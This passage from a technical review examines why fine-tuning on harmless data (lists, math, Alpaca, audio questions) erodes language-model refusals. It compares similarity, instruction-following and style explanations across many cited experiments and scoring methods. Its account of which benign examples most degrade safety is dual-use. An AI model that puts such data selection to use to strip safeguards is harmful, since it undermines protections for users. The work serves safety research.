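The bracket on the right is essentially the score He and colleagues gave each example, its closeness to harmful answers minus its closeness to safe ones. They averaged each reference gradient over a small set of harmful requests and rescaled the gradients because the raw ones biased the scores toward short answers.

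Suppose a model had only two weights, with a harmful direction of (1, 0) and a safe direction of (0, 1). An example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training on it slightly favors the harmful answer over refusal. An example with gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.2 and favors refusal, although it also makes the harmful answer somewhat more probable. An example with gradient (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 because it makes the harmful answer more probable and refusal less probable. A score based only on closeness to harmful answers would rank this last example below the first, even though it does much more damage.

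Calculating gradients for every example in a dataset takes a lot of compute, so He and colleagues also tried a measure that takes less. They took the model's representation at the last token of each answer and measured its cosine similarity to the representations of harmful examples, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. They reasoned that examples with similar representations should have similar effects on the model in training.

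That reasoning leaves something out. For one token in one layer, the gradient combines two vectors: the layer's input $x$ and the error signal $\delta$ that training sends back to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(x\cdot x')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this form to compare gradients with little compute. When two inputs have similar representations, the examples interact strongly, but the error signals determine whether training on one raises or lowers the probability of the other.

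The derivation holds for a single small step from the original weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so the score is better suited to ranking examples than to predicting how many harmful requests a model will answer.

### Which ordinary examples do the damage

He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, after removing openly harmful examples and refusals. They then tested it on the AdvBench requests, counting an answer as harmful only if GPT-3.5 gave it the top harmfulness score. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the requests. The table shows the percentage of requests it complied with after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

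| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 most similar by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 highest by two-sided gradient score | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 lowest by two-sided gradient score | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The Alpaca results are the best single piece of evidence for the similarity view. Luxi He and colleagues ranked the examples before any fine-tuning, using only the aligned model's representations and gradients, and the ranking distinguished sets that barely affected refusal from sets that severely weakened it. The most similar examples did about as much damage as an equal number of openly harmful ones. They did twice as much damage as the full Alpaca dataset, but that comparison is loose because the full-dataset run used one pass and larger batches.

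The same examples also affected other models. Llama-3-8B reached 57.0% after training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat were most similar to those of harmful examples, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples. Gemma-7B reached 49.3%, compared with 34.2%. The advantage over random data was smaller than in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which would be expected if different models share only part of the resemblance.

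Other results in the paper fit the view less well. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%), although the runs varied widely. Scoring examples only by how close their gradients were to those of harmful answers also failed. On Alpaca, the closest examples gave 46.6% and the furthest gave 53.1%. On Dolly, the closest gave only 4.9% and the furthest 47.9%, the reverse of what the simplest form of the view predicts. The derivation suggests that this score fails because a harmful answer and a refusal are both fluent English replies to the same request, so their gradients probably have a good deal in common. A score that ignores refusals cannot separate examples that push the model toward harmful answers from examples that push it toward both harmful answers and refusals.

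He et al. also used aggressive training settings, with full fine-tuning for five epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Guo et al. later adopted these settings for Llama-3.1-8B, where the examples that should have been safest did far more damage than the 3.8% in the table.

### Lists and arithmetic

He and colleagues read through the high-scoring examples and found mostly lists and mathematics. Every top Alpaca example by representation score was a request answered with a numbered or bulleted list, such as five ways to motivate yourself. The top examples by gradient score were more varied. When the reference was harmful requests about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 were requests for a list. Hate speech as the reference gave 32 examples of mathematics or unit conversions, including a request for the sum of 2 and 6. A Dolly example near the top gave numbered steps for brewing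 tea.

The list format explains only part of the increase in harmful compliance. Training on randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca led to a harmful compliance rate of 39.4%, three times the rate for random examples of all kinds. Training on the lists most similar to harmful answers led to 71.0%, so selecting by similarity had an effect beyond that of the list format. Training on random mathematics examples from Alpaca led to 56.3%.

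The mathematics result appears to conflict with the evidence that training on GSM8K usually leaves refusal intact. He et al. also trained on GSM8K, and 100 random problems raised harmful compliance from 0% to 41.0%. The problems with the highest gradient scores raised it to 53.4%, and those with the lowest to 19.4%. Eiras et al. found no such rise in the same Llama model, but they used LoRA and less than half the learning rate. Cao et al. also used LoRA for all their GSM8K runs. Training on mathematics may well be safe in most models with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

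Comparing representations also worked poorly on GSM8K. Training on the 100 problems whose representations were most similar to those of harmful examples gave 18.3%, while training on the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. He et al. concluded that gradients are more reliable, since a representation does not show how training on the example would change the model.

Even the gradient figures don't closely match the damage. The average cosine similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. To a first-order approximation, training on random Alpaca examples should therefore make harmful answers less probable, yet it raised compliance to 13%. GSM8K did as much damage as the lists with a fifth of the similarity. These figures omit the effect on refusals and everything that happens after the first training step, which must explain some of the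 mismatch.

He et al. computed gradients over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether it is a refusal. Their score therefore largely measures whether an example trains the model to open its reply as a harmful answer would. They suggested that the selected data may shift the opening from an apology to the first item of a list. On this account, the similarity view is close to the style view, and the high scores for lists are evidence for both.

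### Gradient similarity in a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues applied gradient similarity to 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning collection. They compared whole answers instead of the first ten tokens, used 43,469 unsafe answers as the reference, and did not subtract similarity to safe answers. Leaving out the fifth of the data most similar to the unsafe answers made three small models somewhat more resistant to attack.

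Gradient similarity scores showed differences between examples that are hard to see in the text. When a language model graded the examples for unsafe content, almost the same share of each of three mathematics subsets, 15.4% to 15.6%, ranked in the worst fifth. When the examples were ranked by gradient similarity, the shares were 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. Within the mathematics data, word problems that carry quantities through a story tended to have high similarity scores, as did solutions containing error messages from failed Python code. Problems with explicit algebra tended to score low. Among programming examples, simple requests to write a Python function scored high.

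Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, and they did not train on each kind of example separately to see which kinds weaken refusal. They say very direct examples might reinforce immediate compliance. If so, gradient similarity would be a sign of the habit that the instruction-following view describes, not a separate cause.

They also tested whether texts with very different content can have similar gradients. They used models that earlier researchers had trained on insecure code, which had caused the models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they compared an insecure program with a secure one, the insecure program's gradient was closer to that of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Insecure code is not ordinary data, and these gradients came from models that had already changed.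 Still, the Mistral result shows that a program and a piece of harmful advice can push the weights in related directions.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied similarity by varying the safety data from which the model had learned to refuse, while keeping the later training data fixed. Developers rarely release their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned models. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 instruction-following conversations, mixed with refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written in reply to 7,774 harmful prompts.

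For each later dataset, they ranked these safety examples by how similar their representations were to those of that dataset. They trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar examples or a random selection, then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI requests that a classifier labeled harmful.

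| Safety data | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.33 | 55.33 | 55.67 |
| all 7,774 | 3.33 | 32.33 | 29.67 |
| 5,000 similar | 7.00 | 44.67 | 39.00 |
| 5,000 random | 6.67 | 41.33 | 36.67 |
| 5,000 dissimilar | 6.67 | 39.67 | 35.67 |
| 1,000 similar | 21.67 | 48.33 | 55.00 |
| 1,000 random | 21.67 | 56.33 | 48.67 |
| 1,000 dissimilar | 21.33 | 45.33 | 47.67 |

With 5,000 safety examples, the results fall in the order Hsiung and colleagues predicted. The gap between similar and dissimilar sets after training on Alpaca is 5 points, or 15 answers if the test had 300 requests, as the percentages suggest. Repeat runs in Cao and colleagues' grid differed by about that much by chance alone, and Hsiung and colleagues do not report how much their results varied across repeat runs.

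With 1,000 examples, the random set did worst after training on Alpaca, at 56.33%. If similarity determined the result, the random set should have fallen between the other two. Its figure is slightly above the 55.33% for a model trained without safety data, so training on Alpaca removed the entire benefit of those 1,000 refusals.

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B, two Gemma-2 models and a small Qwen3 model, which makes nine comparisons for each later dataset. The dissimilar safety data gave the lowest harmfulness in all eighteen comparisons. On SAMSum, the similar set always gave the highest harmfulness, with the random set in between. On Alpaca, however, the random set gave the highest harmfulness in six of the nine comparisons. Dissimilar safety data do seem to last better, but the Alpaca results give little sign that damage rises steadily with similarity.

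Part of the advantage may also predate the later training, because the dissimilar examples may have taught refusal better. In Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, models trained on similar sets started at 16.67% on average and those trained on dissimilar sets at 10.33%. After Alpaca, the gap was about 4 points, smaller than the average gap at the start. This objection does not apply to Llama-2-7B, where the starting rates were almost equal. The amount of safety data also mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 examples left Llama-2-7B at 32.33% after Alpaca, lower than any selection of 5,000.

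This study appears to conflict with the two-sided score. He and colleagues counted closeness to refusals in an ordinary example's favor, while Hsiung and colleagues found that closeness to safety data made refusal less durable. One way to reconcile the findings is through the product $(x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta')$. Representations mainly reflect the inputs. If ordinary data activate the same parts of the network as safety data but require a different kind of answer, the overlap strengthens the conflict between them. Gradients also include the error signals, so closeness to a refusal's gradient means training on the example supports the refusal.

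Hsiung and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which overlapping data concentrate later updates on the weights that hold the safety behavior. However, their direct test used openly harmful training data and compared only representations. They also found that harmless examples that closely resembled one another could do more damage than examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones.

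### A mathematical account of data similarity

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on what a model loses when a developer fine-tunes it for a task while trying to preserve its safety. The developer lacks the original safety data and uses a substitute set. The training loss is the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the substitute data. Chen and colleagues assume that the model is flexible enough to learn all the target answers.

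Their first theorem limits how far the trained model can fall short on the original safety data. The limit contains a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, plus terms that grow as the substitute requests and answers differ more from the original ones, so a closer substitute gives a stronger guarantee. In ordinary fine-tuning $\lambda$ is zero, which makes the $1/\lambda$ term infinite, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

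The second theorem concerns the task. If $G_f$ is the model's shortfall on the task data, then

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\hat{\mu}(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over requests $x$ that can occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ in the safety data, and the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term measures how much the safety answers $\hat{\mu}(x)$ differ from the task answers $\mu_f(x)$. A shared request adds to the sum only if its answers differ between the two datasets.

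This theorem makes precise the idea that two datasets conflict where they overlap, but it is too narrow to explain the accidental loss of refusal. Ordinary data contain no harmful requests, so they may have no requests in common with the safety data. In that case the sum has no terms, and the theorem allows the model to learn both datasets perfectly. Real models lose refusals because training on one request changes their answers to others, which the formula doesn't account for.

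Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data and measured how well Llama-2-7B retained it. Retention was better when the substitute answers came from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers, than when they came from an older model. This result supports the first theorem as a statement about data in general, but the experiments did not test refusal of harmful requests.

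### Resemblance in sound

A spoken question can resemble a harmful one in its words or its sound, so audio is useful for studying which kind of similarity matters. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that take speech as input and answer in text. Their main training set held 6,083 spoken factual questions, recorded by speakers with 11 English accents. For each model, they selected the quarter of the recordings closest to spoken harmful requests, judging closeness either by the transcript or by a separate speech model sensitive to voice and recording conditions. All training used LoRA and left the audio encoder unchanged.

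The table gives harmful compliance on spoken AdvBench requests, in percent.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in words | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 | 34.62 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 20.19 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 9.42 | 23.46 |

Training on harmless recordings weakened Kimi-Audio's safety most when their wording resembled that of harmful ones, and Qwen2.5-Omni's most when they sounded similar. Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on recordings that sounded like the harmful ones. Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model processes audio before passing it to its language model. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoded sound on unaltered, while Audio Flamingo 3 compresses it, which they say discards much of the detail about the voice. If so, whether a harmless example resembles a harmful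 one depends on the model as well as the data.

A comparison with text supports that reading. Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on written transcripts of the selected questions instead of the recordings, with the same answers. Harmful compliance in Audio Flamingo 3 fell to 2.12% after training on transcripts and rose to 20.19% after training on audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it was higher after training on transcripts (16.35%) than on audio (9.42%).

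Some of the matches look absurd to a human reader. By a measure that combines words and sound, a question about when scientists developed the polio vaccine was closest to a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network. The question's target answer was "1955", so lists cannot explain this match.

Roh and colleagues produced all the harmful requests with one text-to-speech program, so harmless examples that sound close to them may partly just sound like a synthetic voice. In a second training set, which also used synthetic speech, some harmless questions were at a distance of zero from harmful ones. An exploratory test with background noise also suggests that the sound of the recordings matters. Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance was 87.12% after training on the original recordings, but 0.96% when Roh and colleagues added café noise to them and 18.46% when they added traffic noise.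 The words were the same in each case, so their similarity to harmful requests cannot have been sufficient to cause the damage.

The 87.12% result depends heavily on which harmful requests are tested and which recordings are used for training. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the same Kimi-Audio model's rate rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. Training on the closest half of the recordings instead of the closest quarter gave 27.50% on AdvBench, while training on a random three-quarters gave 32.69%. Training on the most distant recordings usually preserved refusal in two of the three models, but not in Qwen2.5-Omni.

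If resemblance depends on the model, the similarity view could explain the exception in the grid of Cao and colleagues, OLMo-2-13B's loss of refusal after fine-tuning on GSM8K. School mathematics might be close to harmful answers in OLMo-2-13B and far from them in the other models. Comparing the gradients of GSM8K problems and harmful answers across the eight models, before any fine-tuning, would test this.

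## The view that models learn to follow instructions more readily

On the instruction-following view, training on ordinary data weakens refusal because the examples show requests being met. Alpaca's request for health tips, Dolly's request about brewing tea and GSM8K's problem about Natalia's clips differ in content, but each target answer does what the user asked. After training on thousands of such examples and almost none that decline a request, the model becomes more likely to comply with any request, including a harmful one. Nearly every example therefore contributes a little to the damage, whereas the similarity view attributes it to particular harmless examples.

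### Competing objectives

The underlying argument comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who asked in *Jailbroken* why some prompts get safety-trained models to give harmful answers. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and most requests allow it to do all three. But with some prompts, the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or writing text that is very unlikely given the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues called this problem competing objectives. They argued that making models larger would not solve it, because the conflict comes from the goals of training, not from a lack of ability.

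Qi and colleagues named the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as a possible cause of the shift in behavior on harmful requests. A prompt changes how a model balances these goals in one conversation, whereas fine-tuning could change the balance in every conversation.

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Let $C$ be the model's general readiness to answer, and let $R(x)$ be how strongly request $x$ inclines it to refuse. Suppose the probability of an answer is

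$$p(\text{answer}\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(C-R(x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The table uses invented values to show what happens if fine-tuning raises $C$ from 3 to 6.

| Request | $R(x)$ | Answered at $C=3$ | Answered at $C=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | −4 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| harmless but alarming | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| harmful | 6 | 5% | 50% |

The model complies with more harmful requests and wrongly refuses fewer harmless ones. Its behavior on ordinary requests hardly changes, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the shift.

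The model also explains why the drift usually goes toward compliance. When a training example shows a request being answered, its push on $C$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\text{answer}\mid x)}{\partial C}=1-p(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

which is never negative. But the push is only as large as the model's current probability of refusing. For the ordinary request in the table it is about 0.0009, and for the harmless but alarming one it is 0.5, more than 500 times as much.

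### Models trained only to be helpful

Bianchi and colleagues provided early evidence that models tuned only to be helpful are unsafe. They used LoRA to train three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and compared them with versions also trained on safety data. They tested the models on several sets of requests, including malicious instructions and requests for hate speech. An automatic judge trained on human ratings scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's content moderation tool gave a second score. Both rated answers as more harmful when training had included no safety data, and results were similar for all three base models. The researchers also read the first 50 answers that the Alpaca-only LLaMA 7B gave to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

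The Alpaca-only model tended to comply when told to write an argument for a prejudiced claim, but it tended to give a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with such a claim. This fits the idea that instruction training had taught it specifically to carry out instructions.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that researchers now often call a model "helpful-only" if its developers trained it to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues' models were helpful-only in a weaker sense, because their training data lacked safety examples.

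These models also started as base models, so they had no safety training to lose. The experiment therefore shows only that training for helpfulness does not produce reliable refusal, not that it removes refusal. Training on more examples of helpfulness also did not keep raising the rate of harmful answers. In Hsiung and colleagues' Llama 2 model without safety data, further training on Alpaca lowered the rate somewhat.

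However, base models may already have some refusal behavior that training could remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by giving models 100 harmful instructions and counting replies that opened with stock refusal phrases. Three base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

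The models may have learned some of these refusals from other chatbots' replies in their training data. Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, date from after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may contain its replies. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before that release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13%.

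Bianchi and colleagues trained the same LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, after which it gave mostly unsafe answers to malicious instructions. Together, the two results suggest that instruction training removed refusals, but the studies used different requests and counting methods. Many of the base model's refusals were also what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning the model claimed it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Instruction training could turn such replies into answers just by making the model more capable.

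### Why open-ended instructions should do more damage

The requests in Alpaca vary so widely that almost the only rule that fits them all is to do what the user asks. Every example in GSM8K fits a narrower rule, which is to solve word problems step by step. Learning this narrower rule is unlikely to change how a model responds to harmful requests. The view therefore predicts more damage from instruction-style data than from task-style data, as Cao and colleagues found in most models. It also predicts damage from Code-Alpaca, whose requests are narrow in subject but still open-ended.

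The wording of the tests may add to the contrast. Many harmful test requests are instructions, such as "Provide a list of" or "Explain how to". Bianchi and colleagues found that refusals learned from harmful questions carried over only partly to harmful instructions. A model's greater readiness to answer might also carry over best to requests phrased like its training data. If so, tests written as instructions would understate any damage from data written as questions.

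Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tried to measure how strongly each ordinary example teaches compliance. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average representation of the refusals from that of the harmful answers. The result is a "compliance direction" $v$. With $h$ for the average representation of a reply, the score of a training example is

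$$s=\bigl(h(\text{target answer})-h(\text{model's own answer})\bigr)\cdot v$$

To save computation, they estimated the second term from the last token of the request. They then used LoRA to train three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring, 1,000 lowest-scoring or 1,000 random examples. The table shows the percentage of answers to DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, that a safety classifier labeled harmful.

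| Model | Dataset | Before | Random | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| | Dolly | 12.8 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| | Dolly | 11.0 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| | Dolly | 9.5 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

The score separates damaging examples from safe ones very well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report that open-ended questions were more likely to cause damage and that their answers tended to be longer, as the instruction-following view would suggest.

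However, the results fit the similarity view almost as well. The direction runs from refusals to harmful answers, so a high score also means that an example resembles a harmful answer more than a refusal. The score is similar to the two-sided score of He and colleagues, but uses representations instead of gradients. Movement along the direction also tracked GPT-4's ratings of compliance across several datasets, including harmless ones, which supports the compliance reading.

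A second experiment gives the instruction-following view more support. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 10,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the training without the highest-scoring fifth. Removing those examples lowered the rate on DirectHarm4 from 61.8% to 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.8% to 26.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both rates were still nearly three times as high as before fine-tuning, so the highest-scoring examples did not cause all of the damage. The Dolly results from the same experiment are harder to trust because one comparison method has identical figures for two different models on all three benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

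Training can also make a model more compliant without changing its weights. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model sends another its internal vectors instead of text. The researchers trained only the link between the two, on harmless tasks, and left the receiving model frozen. The probability that the receiver's first token began a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.94 with an untrained link, and 0.29 with the trained one. Because its weights were frozen, the receiver could not have lost its ability to refuse. The paper suggests that the drop occurred because the training rewarded completing tasks and did nothing to preserve refusals. This resembles the original argument about prompts, except that the researchers trained the input instead of writing it.

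### Refusals already present in ordinary data

General datasets often include some refusals, especially if a chatbot wrote the answers. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. One such model, Vicuna, declined to explain how to kill someone.

In the simple model, a few refusals could have a large effect, because a training example in which the model refuses pushes $C$ down by $p(\text{answer}\mid x)$. For the harmful request in the first table, this push is about 0.05, or about 50 times the upward push from an ordinary answered request.

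Incidental refusals may also explain the results for the lowest-scoring examples in *DataShield*. Training on them made the models safer than before in five of the six comparisons, which should not happen if all 1,000 responses fulfilled the request. A refusal would get a very low score, and Qi and colleagues' filtering showed that both datasets contain possible refusals. Even a few hundred among 1,000 examples could have a strong effect.

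A comparison of two general-purpose datasets gives similar evidence. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained base models on 12,000 examples from either Tulu 3 or OpenThoughts, which contains worked reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1. They treated both as general-purpose data. In further runs, they added about 1,300 examples from their own dataset, also called FalseReject, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful AdvBench requests that were safe, and the percentage of answers to harmless but alarming OR-Bench requests that were useful. Partial help that avoids anything harmful counts as both safe and useful.

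| Base model | Training data | Safe on AdvBench | Useful on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Tulu 3 | 100.0 | 44.6 |
| | Tulu 3 + FalseReject | 100.0 | 64.7 |
| | OpenThoughts | 17.1 | 98.3 |
| | OpenThoughts + FalseReject | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu 3 | 100.0 | 53.3 |
| | Tulu 3 + FalseReject | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| | OpenThoughts | 32.3 | 97.8 |
| | OpenThoughts + FalseReject | 100.0 | 99.9 |

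Training on Tulu 3 alone produced models that refused nearly everything harmful and much that only looked harmful. Training on OpenThoughts alone had the opposite effect. The most likely reason is that the Tulu 3 mixture includes safety data, such as CoCoNot. But the two datasets also differ in subject, style and answer length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusals. To isolate it, researchers would need to train the same aligned model on one dataset with and without its refusals.

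### Over-refusal as a test

If ordinary training makes a model more willing to answer requests in general, the model should refuse fewer harmless requests as it complies with more harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that researchers test this with sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, such as XSTest and OR-Bench.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models without safety training as refusing neither kind, while safety-trained models often refuse both. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the model trained on the most safety data refused more than half of 50 harmless test questions.

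*OPIUM* (2026) strengthened refusal directly by adding a vector associated with it to a model's representations while the model ran. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the model also fully answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 56.3% to 38.4%. A method designed to separate the two effects raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance was still 27.5%.

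The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is indirect. Cao and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful requests from a model's representation just before it begins its answer. In the original models, the probe flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench. It therefore seems to track the model's inclination to refuse more than whether a request is harmful. Fine-tuning that weakened refusal also weakened the probe's signal on harmful requests. Refusal of harmless prompts probably fell too, but Cao and colleagues report no refusal rates for the OR-Bench prompts.

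A general loss of refusal would also make over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests fall together, so even a clear joint fall would not single out the instruction-following view. If the two moved separately, that would count against the view's simplest version, in which training changes only $C$. The FalseReject results show that they can. Adding FalseReject to Tulu 3 reduced over-refusal without making AdvBench answers less safe. Adding it to OpenThoughts raised the share of safe answers from 17.1% to 100% in Llama-3-8B, although the added requests were all harmless and the added answers avoided outright refusals.

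The content of those answers probably explains the result. Each one distinguishes safe from unsafe readings of the request, helps with the safe reading and warns about the unsafe one. An example that helps the user can therefore also teach caution. The outcome may be different when answers lack such explanations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it once refused can also make it answer harmful ones.

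The choice of harmless requests in training also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) combined safety data with different sets of harmless examples. In one Llama 2 experiment, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply when the harmless examples came from Alpaca. Refusals stayed much lower when the examples shared harmless features with the harmful requests in the safety data, and safety still improved. This agrees with the simple model, in which examples near the boundary have a much stronger effect than ordinary ones.

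### Results the view does not explain

Mathematics is the clearest problem for this view. Among the models that Cao and colleagues tested, training on GSM8K weakened refusal only in OLMo-2-13B, and training on medical exam questions did not weaken it in that model. Neither version of the view explains these results. If a narrow rule is enough to learn GSM8K, training on it should leave refusal intact in every model. If every answered request weakens refusal, both datasets should do some damage in all of them.

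The increase in compliance is also less general than the view suggests. If training made a model more willing to answer in general, unsafe answers should increase in every language. But after training on both Korean and English, Nikkumbh and colleagues detected an increase in Korean and not in English.

The shift also seems to vary across harmful requests in one language. If training only raised $C$, the first requests to get through would be those that the original model was closest to answering. Cao and colleagues tested whether the original model's probe scores predicted which requests a fine-tuned model would answer. The median result for each model was between 0.45 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores from the fine-tuned models predicted this better, at 0.70 to 0.96. The probe is only a rough measure of how close a model is to answering, but these figures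 suggest that training changed $R(x)$ for particular requests as well as, or instead of, $C$.

A further difficulty for this view is that an aligned model already answers nearly all the requests in Alpaca, so these ordinary examples can teach it almost nothing about whether to answer. Yet training on just 200 of them produces a substantial part of the damage. The target answers differ from the model's own replies mainly in length, layout and opening words.

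## The view that models learn a style of answering

An aligned model has little to learn from Alpaca about whether to answer requests, but it can still learn how to answer them. According to the style view, fine-tuning mainly teaches surface form, such as how requests are worded and how replies open and are laid out. Every training example in a given form ends in an answer, so the model comes to associate that form with answering and becomes more likely to answer harmful requests that share it. For example, after training on many requests for lists, a model should answer harmful requests for lists more often, while its behavior on harmful requests worded in other ways should change less.

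The simple model of compliance from the instruction-following view needs only one more term to express this. Let $s(x)$ be the form of request $x$, and let $A_s$ be the model's readiness to answer requests of form $s$:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(C+A_{s(x)}-R(x)\bigr)$$

Ordinary training raises $C$ on the instruction-following view, while on the style view it raises $A_s$ for the forms in the data and does not change it for other forms. Researchers can distinguish these views by training a model on one form and testing it on harmful requests in several forms.

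### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The style view grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. They suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only which of the many formats it has seen to use in its replies. If so, a small set of examples in a consistent style should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, three-quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test requests, human raters found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

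Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the answers to them were partial or full refusals. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. If a model can learn refusal as a format from so few examples, a few examples in another format might displace it. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model and did not fine-tune it further.

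In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) test more directly how superficial refusal is. They froze all of the Llama 2 base model except its last layer, which turns the final representation into a score for each possible next token, and trained a correction to that layer to imitate the chat version of Llama 2. Such a correction can change which words the model picks, but not how it combines the words it has read. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 66% of AdvBench requests. With the correction it gave none, the same as the chat model. The correction also raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 3.7% to 14.0%, but the chat model scored 23.0%. On these tests, changing the choice of words was therefore enough to reproduce the chat model's refusals, but not its arithmetic.

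The last layer of that model has about 131 million weights, so "superficial" does not mean small here. In the same study, training the base model on the LIMA data raised its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%, which is a reason to doubt that 13 refusals do much to prevent such answers.

Other researchers dispute the hypothesis as a general account of alignment. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning keeps improving as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, and they called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They replace them with the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$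 on a task $T$ when it has access to the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

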